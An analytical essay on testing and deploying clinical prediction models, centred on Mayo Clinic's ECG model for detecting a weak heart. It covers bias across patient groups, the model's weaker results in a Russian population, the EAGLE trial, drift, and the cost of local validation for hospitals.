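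The American Heart Association published replacements, called the PREVENT equations, in 2023. They cover ages 30 to 79 and do not use race, and US blood pressure guidelines adopted them in 2025. By then, doctors had used the older equations, with known errors, for about a decade while researchers worked on better ones, which is roughly what Halamka recommends.

The 2022 article favours "guardrails" that warn doctors of likely errors but still show them the unreliable prediction. His 2025 rule would bar use of the model for the excluded patients. The rule seems safer when errors are serious, because doctors may not act on a warning. In Obermeyer's study of the cost model, doctors barely corrected the scores.

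### Who gains when some are left out

One objection is that the excluded patients fall further behind. Suppose doctors without a model find 70% of sick patients in group A and 60% in group B. If the hospital adopts a model only for group A and doctors then find 90% of sick patients in that group, nobody in group B is worse off, but the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 30.

Group B could also end up worse off than before if both groups depend on the same scarce service. Halamka told KFF that patients can wait six weeks for a heart ultrasound because there are too few technicians. A model used on group A could lengthen group B's wait by sending more people for ultrasounds, or shorten it by sparing healthy people unnecessary scans, so a hospital would need to track waiting times for both groups.

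Halamka and colleagues reply that holding back a useful model sacrifices "the good in pursuit of the perfect", and that it is better to build something for the people left out. They suggest using data from smartphones, fitness devices and social media, and from networks of hospitals that share de-identified records. This is promising for some people, but immigrants who avoid electronic records because they fear identification by federal authorities may not want a developer to have their phone data either. Collecting more data about each person in a small Native American population would not increase the number of people in it.

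The reply is convincing when the excluded patients keep the care they already had and someone is responsible for improving the model for them. If no one is responsible, a developer who can already sell the model for most patients has less reason to improve it for the rest. A hospital could require, as a condition of purchase, that the developer report new results for the excluded group by a set date.

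Equal accuracy does not ensure equal benefit, as Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge, because the benefit also depends on the care that follows. A positive result can also be more likely to be correct in one group than in another. Suppose a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% in two groups of 1,000 patients. If 200 patients in the first group are sick, the model correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 80, so 69% of those flagged are sick. If only 50 in the second group are sick, it correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags 95, so 32% of those flagged are sick. The second group would have far more unnecessary follow-up tests for each illness found.

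Finally, Mayo sells the testing that Halamka recommends. Mayo Clinic's *By eliminating bias in AI models and offering access to deidentified data* describes Validate as an "independent third-party source". That description is reasonable for a model that another company built elsewhere, but less so for one developed on Mayo's records, which the same announcement offers to developers through a sister product. It cannot apply to Mayo's own models. Yet Halamka told KFF that Mayo assesses both its own products and other companies' before recommending them to about 50 affiliates, mostly community hospitals. His chief executive has also asked him to spread algorithms that pass the assessment so that they reach 4 billion people by 2030.

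The 2022 paper declares no competing interests, although two of its three authors work for Mayo Clinic Platform. But it proposes several testing laboratories and more than one certifying body, so another laboratory could repeat Mayo's tests. If Mayo also published the number of patients used to calculate each percentage, a hospital could judge how far to trust the result for a small group.

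## Gathering data from many sites and testing at each hospital

Labels and limits on use help hospitals handle existing models. Halamka's other two remedies are broader training data and testing at each hospital. The evidence for local testing is stronger, and some of the best of it comes from Mayo.

### More patients and different patients

Halamka and colleagues distinguish two things that a network of hospitals adds to a developer's data: more patients ("breadth") and different kinds of patients ("spread"). Another million records from Minnesota would add breadth, making a model's estimates more precise for Minnesotans, but would give the developer little information about anyone in rural Georgia. Cerrato and Halamka (2024) argue for spread in *How AI drives innovation in cardiovascular medicine*, writing that an algorithm tested on mostly affluent patients in suburban Southern California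 "can hardly be expected to perform properly" among poor patients in New York City.

Their solution is a distributed data network, in which several institutions make records available without pooling them. Each institution first removes whatever could identify a patient. According to Souers, Mayo dealt with not just names and birthdates but also places, jobs and life events that could identify someone. Developers then train and test models in a secure environment and cannot take the records out. If developers cannot see where patients live or what work they do, they may find it harder to check whether a model works as well for farm workers as for office staff.

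In 2024 Mayo's network, Platform_Connect, covered more than 40 million people, 10 million of them from Mayo. Cerrato and Halamka name Mercy Health, Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein in Brazil, University Health Network in Canada and Sheba Medical Center in Israel as other members. In May 2026 Halamka told KFF about work with eight countries and hundreds of millions of records, but he did not say how many of those records outside developers could use.

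The network cannot include people who have no electronic records, and it cannot make very small populations larger. None of the members named in 2024 is in Africa, South Asia or East Asia.

### A search for unequal care

Cerrato and colleagues describe a project with far more data. Mayo and Duke University's medical school were working with Change Healthcare, a medical claims processor, to analyse over 35.1 billion healthcare events and 15.7 billion insurance claims. The company also supplied social details about roughly 125 million unnamed people, including education, household and economic vulnerability.

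The researchers were studying care rather than algorithms, although the paper's abstract describes the project as evaluating records "for bias". They looked at how often people with diabetes had a standard blood test and used telemedicine, and compared this with facts such as education, country of origin, and home and car ownership. They planned to study bowel cancer screening in the same way. Developers could use such work to spot gaps in their data.

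The paper describes the work as under way and gives no results. Halamka mentions no findings from it in his 2024 paper or 2026 interview, so the project shows only what he wants to measure.

### A heart model built on White patients

Halamka presents Mayo's model for detecting a weak heart as an example of good practice. It is also a good test of whether training on narrow data makes a model fail. The model uses an electrocardiogram to detect a low ejection fraction, which means that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out too little of its blood with each beat. Doctors usually measure ejection fraction with an ultrasound scan. Mayo trained the model on 44,959 patients, 96.2% of them non-Hispanic White, so the training population resembled the Lutherans in Halamka's hypothetical example.

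Noseworthy and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing and Mitigating Bias in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, then tested it on 52,870 other patients.

| Group | Patients tested | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic White | 44,524 | 0.931 |
| Black | 651 | 0.937 |
| Asian | 557 | 0.961 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 331 | 0.937 |
| American Indian or Native Alaskan | 223 | 0.938 |

The model did at least as well for every minority group as for White patients. A version trained only on White patients also had an AUC of at least 0.930 in every group. The tracings varied by race, since a separate network could pick out those of Black patients with an AUC of 0.84, but the model still found weak hearts. The figures for the smaller groups are rough. If 7.8% of the 223 American Indian and Native Alaskan patients had a weak heart, as in Mayo's original study, their AUC depends on about 17 cases.

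Hsieh, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction demonstrates preserved performance*, got a similar result with a different model and records from hospital groups in California, Texas and the Midwest. They kept the number of training tracings the same and changed only which patients the tracings came from. For Black patients, the AUC was 0.925 after training on White patients alone and 0.908 after training on everyone except White patients. For Asian patients, a mixed training set did help, with an AUC of 0.925 compared with 0.907 for White-only training. But the model had already learned the general features of heart tracings from 983,200 recordings in three large collections, so even the "White-only" version had learned from varied data.

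So a racially narrow training set does not always make a model fail. But in the X-ray experiment, having too few images of one sex worsened results for that sex. A weak heart may look much the same on a tracing whatever the patient's race, while male and female chests look different on an X-ray. A developer cannot safely guess whether narrow data will harm a model's results.

### The same model in Russia

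In *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction*, Attia, Tseng and colleagues (2021) ran a real test like the one Halamka imagines at a hospital in Spain. They applied Mayo's model, without retraining, to 4,277 adults from the Russian cities of Arkhangelsk and Novosibirsk. The AUC was 0.82, down from 0.93 at Mayo but still respectable.

Mayo's alert threshold did much worse. It flags anyone the model gives at least a 25.6% chance of having a weak heart. It caught 86.3% of weak hearts at Mayo, but 7 of 26 (27%) in Russia. The researchers also tried lower thresholds.

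| Cut-off | People flagged | Weak hearts found (of 26) | People flagged per weak heart found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.6% (Mayo's) | 118 | 7 | 17 |
| 2.39% | 1,131 | 19 | 60 |
| 1.63% | 1,543 | 22 | 70 |
| 1.27% | 1,866 | 24 | 78 |

The sensitivity of 27% at Mayo's cut-off has a wide 95% confidence interval, 12% to 48%, because there were so few cases, but even the top of that range is far below 86%.

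The most obvious difference between the two groups was how ill they were. Mayo's patients had received an ultrasound as part of their medical care, and 7.8% had a weak heart. The Russians were a sample of the general public aged 35 to 69, and only 0.6% had a weak heart. The electrocardiogram machines were different too, and Attia and colleagues could not establish what caused the drop in AUC.

This supports Halamka's argument better than his example of the Lutherans does, although the danger differs slightly from the one he describes. The model still worked across races within one hospital group, but it missed most people with weak hearts when it was used on the general public instead of patients, with its threshold unchanged.

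### How a hospital tests a model

Cerrato and colleagues argue that a hospital cannot expect an algorithm to perform well unless someone evaluates it on the current local population. They do not give a procedure for this evaluation, but the heart model shows what one would involve.

The hospital first runs the model silently, on past records or current patients, so the predictions do not affect anyone's care. It needs patients whose true condition it knows, in this case people who had an ultrasound soon after a tracing. Those people are likely to be sicker than average, because a doctor had a reason to order the scan. If the hospital plans to screen everyone who has a tracing, it should also scan some people whom doctors would not have sent for one.

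The hospital then compares the AUC and calibration with the developer's. Calibration was poor in Russia, where only 5.9% of the people given a risk of at least 25.6% had a weak heart. The hospital should also count missed cases and false alarms separately for each group of patients.

Next, the hospital sets the alert threshold, based partly on medical judgment and partly on capacity. Lowering the threshold to 1.63% in Russia would have found 15 more weak hearts but sent 1,425 more people for a scan, and a hospital with a six-week wait for ultrasounds might not be able to handle that many. The hospital should check the new threshold on a second set of patients, since a threshold chosen to suit 26 cases will probably look better on those 26 than on later ones. Then it can decide whether to use the model, restrict it, ask for changes or reject it.

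Good results at other hospitals make a model worth trying, but they cannot replace these steps. *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, published in January 2026, reports on a device for detecting low ejection fraction, tested at four sites in different parts of the United States. Among 13,960 patients, the device had an AUC of 0.92, a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 83.6%. Of the patients it flagged, 30.5% had the condition, compared with 7.9% of all the patients. If only 0.6% of all patients had it, as in the Russian study, and the sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 3% of those flagged would have the condition.

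Accuracy can also vary from one outside hospital to the next. The review *Deep learning for electrocardiogram interpretation* describes a model by Yagi and colleagues that did well on data from its own institution but had mixed results at others. A hospital that saw only the best of those results would have been too confident in the model.

### What the randomised trial found

The EAGLE trial tested whether the heart model helps primary care doctors find more weak hearts, as Yao, Rushlow and colleagues (2021) describe in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*. They randomly assigned 120 primary care teams either to see the model's results or to work as usual. When a result was positive, the doctor got an email suggesting an ultrasound. Doctors who neither ordered the scan nor explained why not got follow-up emails, according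 to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*.

The trial covered 22,641 adults. Within 90 days, doctors newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients in the AI group and 1.6% in the other group, a difference of five people per thousand. Among patients with a positive result, the figures were 19.5% and 14.5%. The total number of ultrasounds hardly changed, so the alerts mostly directed scans to people more likely to need them. But about half of the patients in the AI group with a positive result did not get a scan.

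All 45 sites were in Minnesota and Wisconsin, according to Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice*, so the trial provides little evidence about Georgia and even less about Spain. The researchers also did not design it to show whether patients live longer or avoid hospital. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, a review from August 2026, finds the same limit in a later trial on hospital wards.

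Halamka's spoken accounts of this research combine findings from several studies. In his 2021 talk, he credited the randomised trial, EAGLE, with results by race, as Jercich reported, and with an AUC of 0.92. EAGLE's main results are rates of diagnosis, not AUCs. The AUCs by race come from Noseworthy's analysis of past records, and the 0.92 matches a separate Mayo study of 8,600 patients, which Attia and colleagues mention.

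In May 2026 he told KFF that the "Eagle and Beagle study" took 125,000 tracings from consumer devices and helped primary care doctors decide whom to refer. Patients who needed a cardiologist, he said, got there 30% faster. This seems to combine three studies:

- EAGLE used tracings from routine care, not from consumer devices.
- BEAGLE looked for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about 1,000 people at risk of a stroke. Cerrato and Halamka describe it correctly, as a separate study, in their 2024 paper.
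- A smartwatch study collected the 125,610 tracings. Only 421 participants had an ultrasound close enough in time to check the model, and it found 13 of the 16 weak hearts among them, according to the Heart Rhythm Society.

EAGLE's main results do not include the speed of referral. The "30%" may be a recollection of the 32% higher odds of a diagnosis in the AI group.

### When the patients change

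A model can pass a local test and later become less accurate because patients or practice change, a problem called drift. Halamka's example is an algorithm that Mayo built in January 2020 to identify who would benefit from remote care, using data from the people who were then seeking it. By the time Mayo put it into use in March, COVID-19 was moving nearly everyone to telemedicine. Halamka says the share of patients seen remotely rose from 3% to 93%, and he calls the algorithm "completely useless" from then on. He gives no error rates, but his explanation makes sense because the few people who sought remote care before the pandemic poorly represented almost everybody else.

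Cerrato and colleagues give another example from the pandemic, but they seem to confuse two Epic products. They write that the Epic Deterioration Index, which estimates whether a hospital patient is getting worse, also warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They add that "the system" had to be switched off because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and caused false alerts. Epic has a separate model for sepsis, and the paper cites one source for the index's poor performance and another for the shutdown. The sepsis model probably caused the false alerts. The shutdown is still a good example of drift, but it is not evidence about the Deterioration Index.

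Halamka proposes monitoring every model after release, as regulators do with drugs, to see whether it worked and whether it did harm, and then continuing to adjust it. Guidance from the Digital Medicine Society suggests checking incoming data daily and tracking AUC, calibration, how often staff override the model, and results by race, gender, age and language.

Monitoring a model is harder than this list suggests. A patient whom the heart model wrongly clears may never have an ultrasound, so the hospital will not learn of the mistake unless it scans a sample of unflagged patients. If a sepsis warning leads to early treatment and the patient stays well, the records may make a correct alert look like a false alarm. Each adjustment also changes the model, which then needs another test. Ravi Parikh, a doctor quoted by Scientific American, believes that several algorithms got worse during the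 pandemic, and says that many institutions do not routinely monitor theirs.

### Who will do the testing

Small hospitals may not have enough patients for a useful test. To estimate a sensitivity of about 85% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs about 200 people with a weak heart. If 7.9% of those tested have one, as at the four US sites, the hospital needs about 2,500 patients with both a tracing and an ultrasound. To estimate sensitivity equally precisely for a group that makes up a tenth of its patients, it would need about 25,000.

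Staff are scarce too. At Stanford, checking just two models took eight to 10 months, according to *Got cash for the AI babysitter?* in Becker's Hospital Review. Only about one in four health systems or large hospitals has a chief AI officer or an equivalent, HealthLeaders reports, and technology companies can pay specialists far more.

Even Mayo is finding the work expensive. Diaz reported in *Mayo AI chief* on 31 August 2026 that its chief AI officer had found the costs of maintaining clinical AI "far higher" than expected. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *5 lessons from Mayo Clinic's more than 500 AI models*, Mayo has more than 500 models in various stages of deployment and a dedicated team that helps decide who will own each one and how to monitor it. Halamka and Cerrato say in *Are We Deploying AI Algorithms Without Appropriate Oversight?* that Mayo has reviewed over 100 clinical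 applications this year. A community hospital would use fewer models but also have fewer people to look after them.

Halamka expects the FDA to regulate lightly, which would leave most of the testing to companies and hospitals. As a solution for small hospitals, he points to the product assessments Mayo already does for its affiliates. He says institutions able to test algorithms have a "societal responsibility" to spread good ones to those that cannot. Mayo's assessments would spare each affiliate from repeating the same paperwork, and its experts would probably reject many weak products that a small hospital might buy.

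But it would not replace a local test. Halamka says Mayo checks, among other things, the share of flagged patients who are sick, which falls where the disease is rarer. The heart model had also done well at Mayo, but it then missed 19 of 26 weak hearts in Russia at Mayo's own threshold. Mayo also has a commercial interest beyond selling tests. Its finance chief expects royalties and equity from the ventures its Platform creates, according to HealthLeaders.

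Mayo could instead help its affiliates run the test. Its analysts could try a model on each affiliate's records inside the secure environment, and combine results from hospitals with similar patients when one hospital has too few patients. The affiliate would then only need to choose a threshold that keeps alerts to a number its clinics can handle, and have someone check the alerts once the model is in use.
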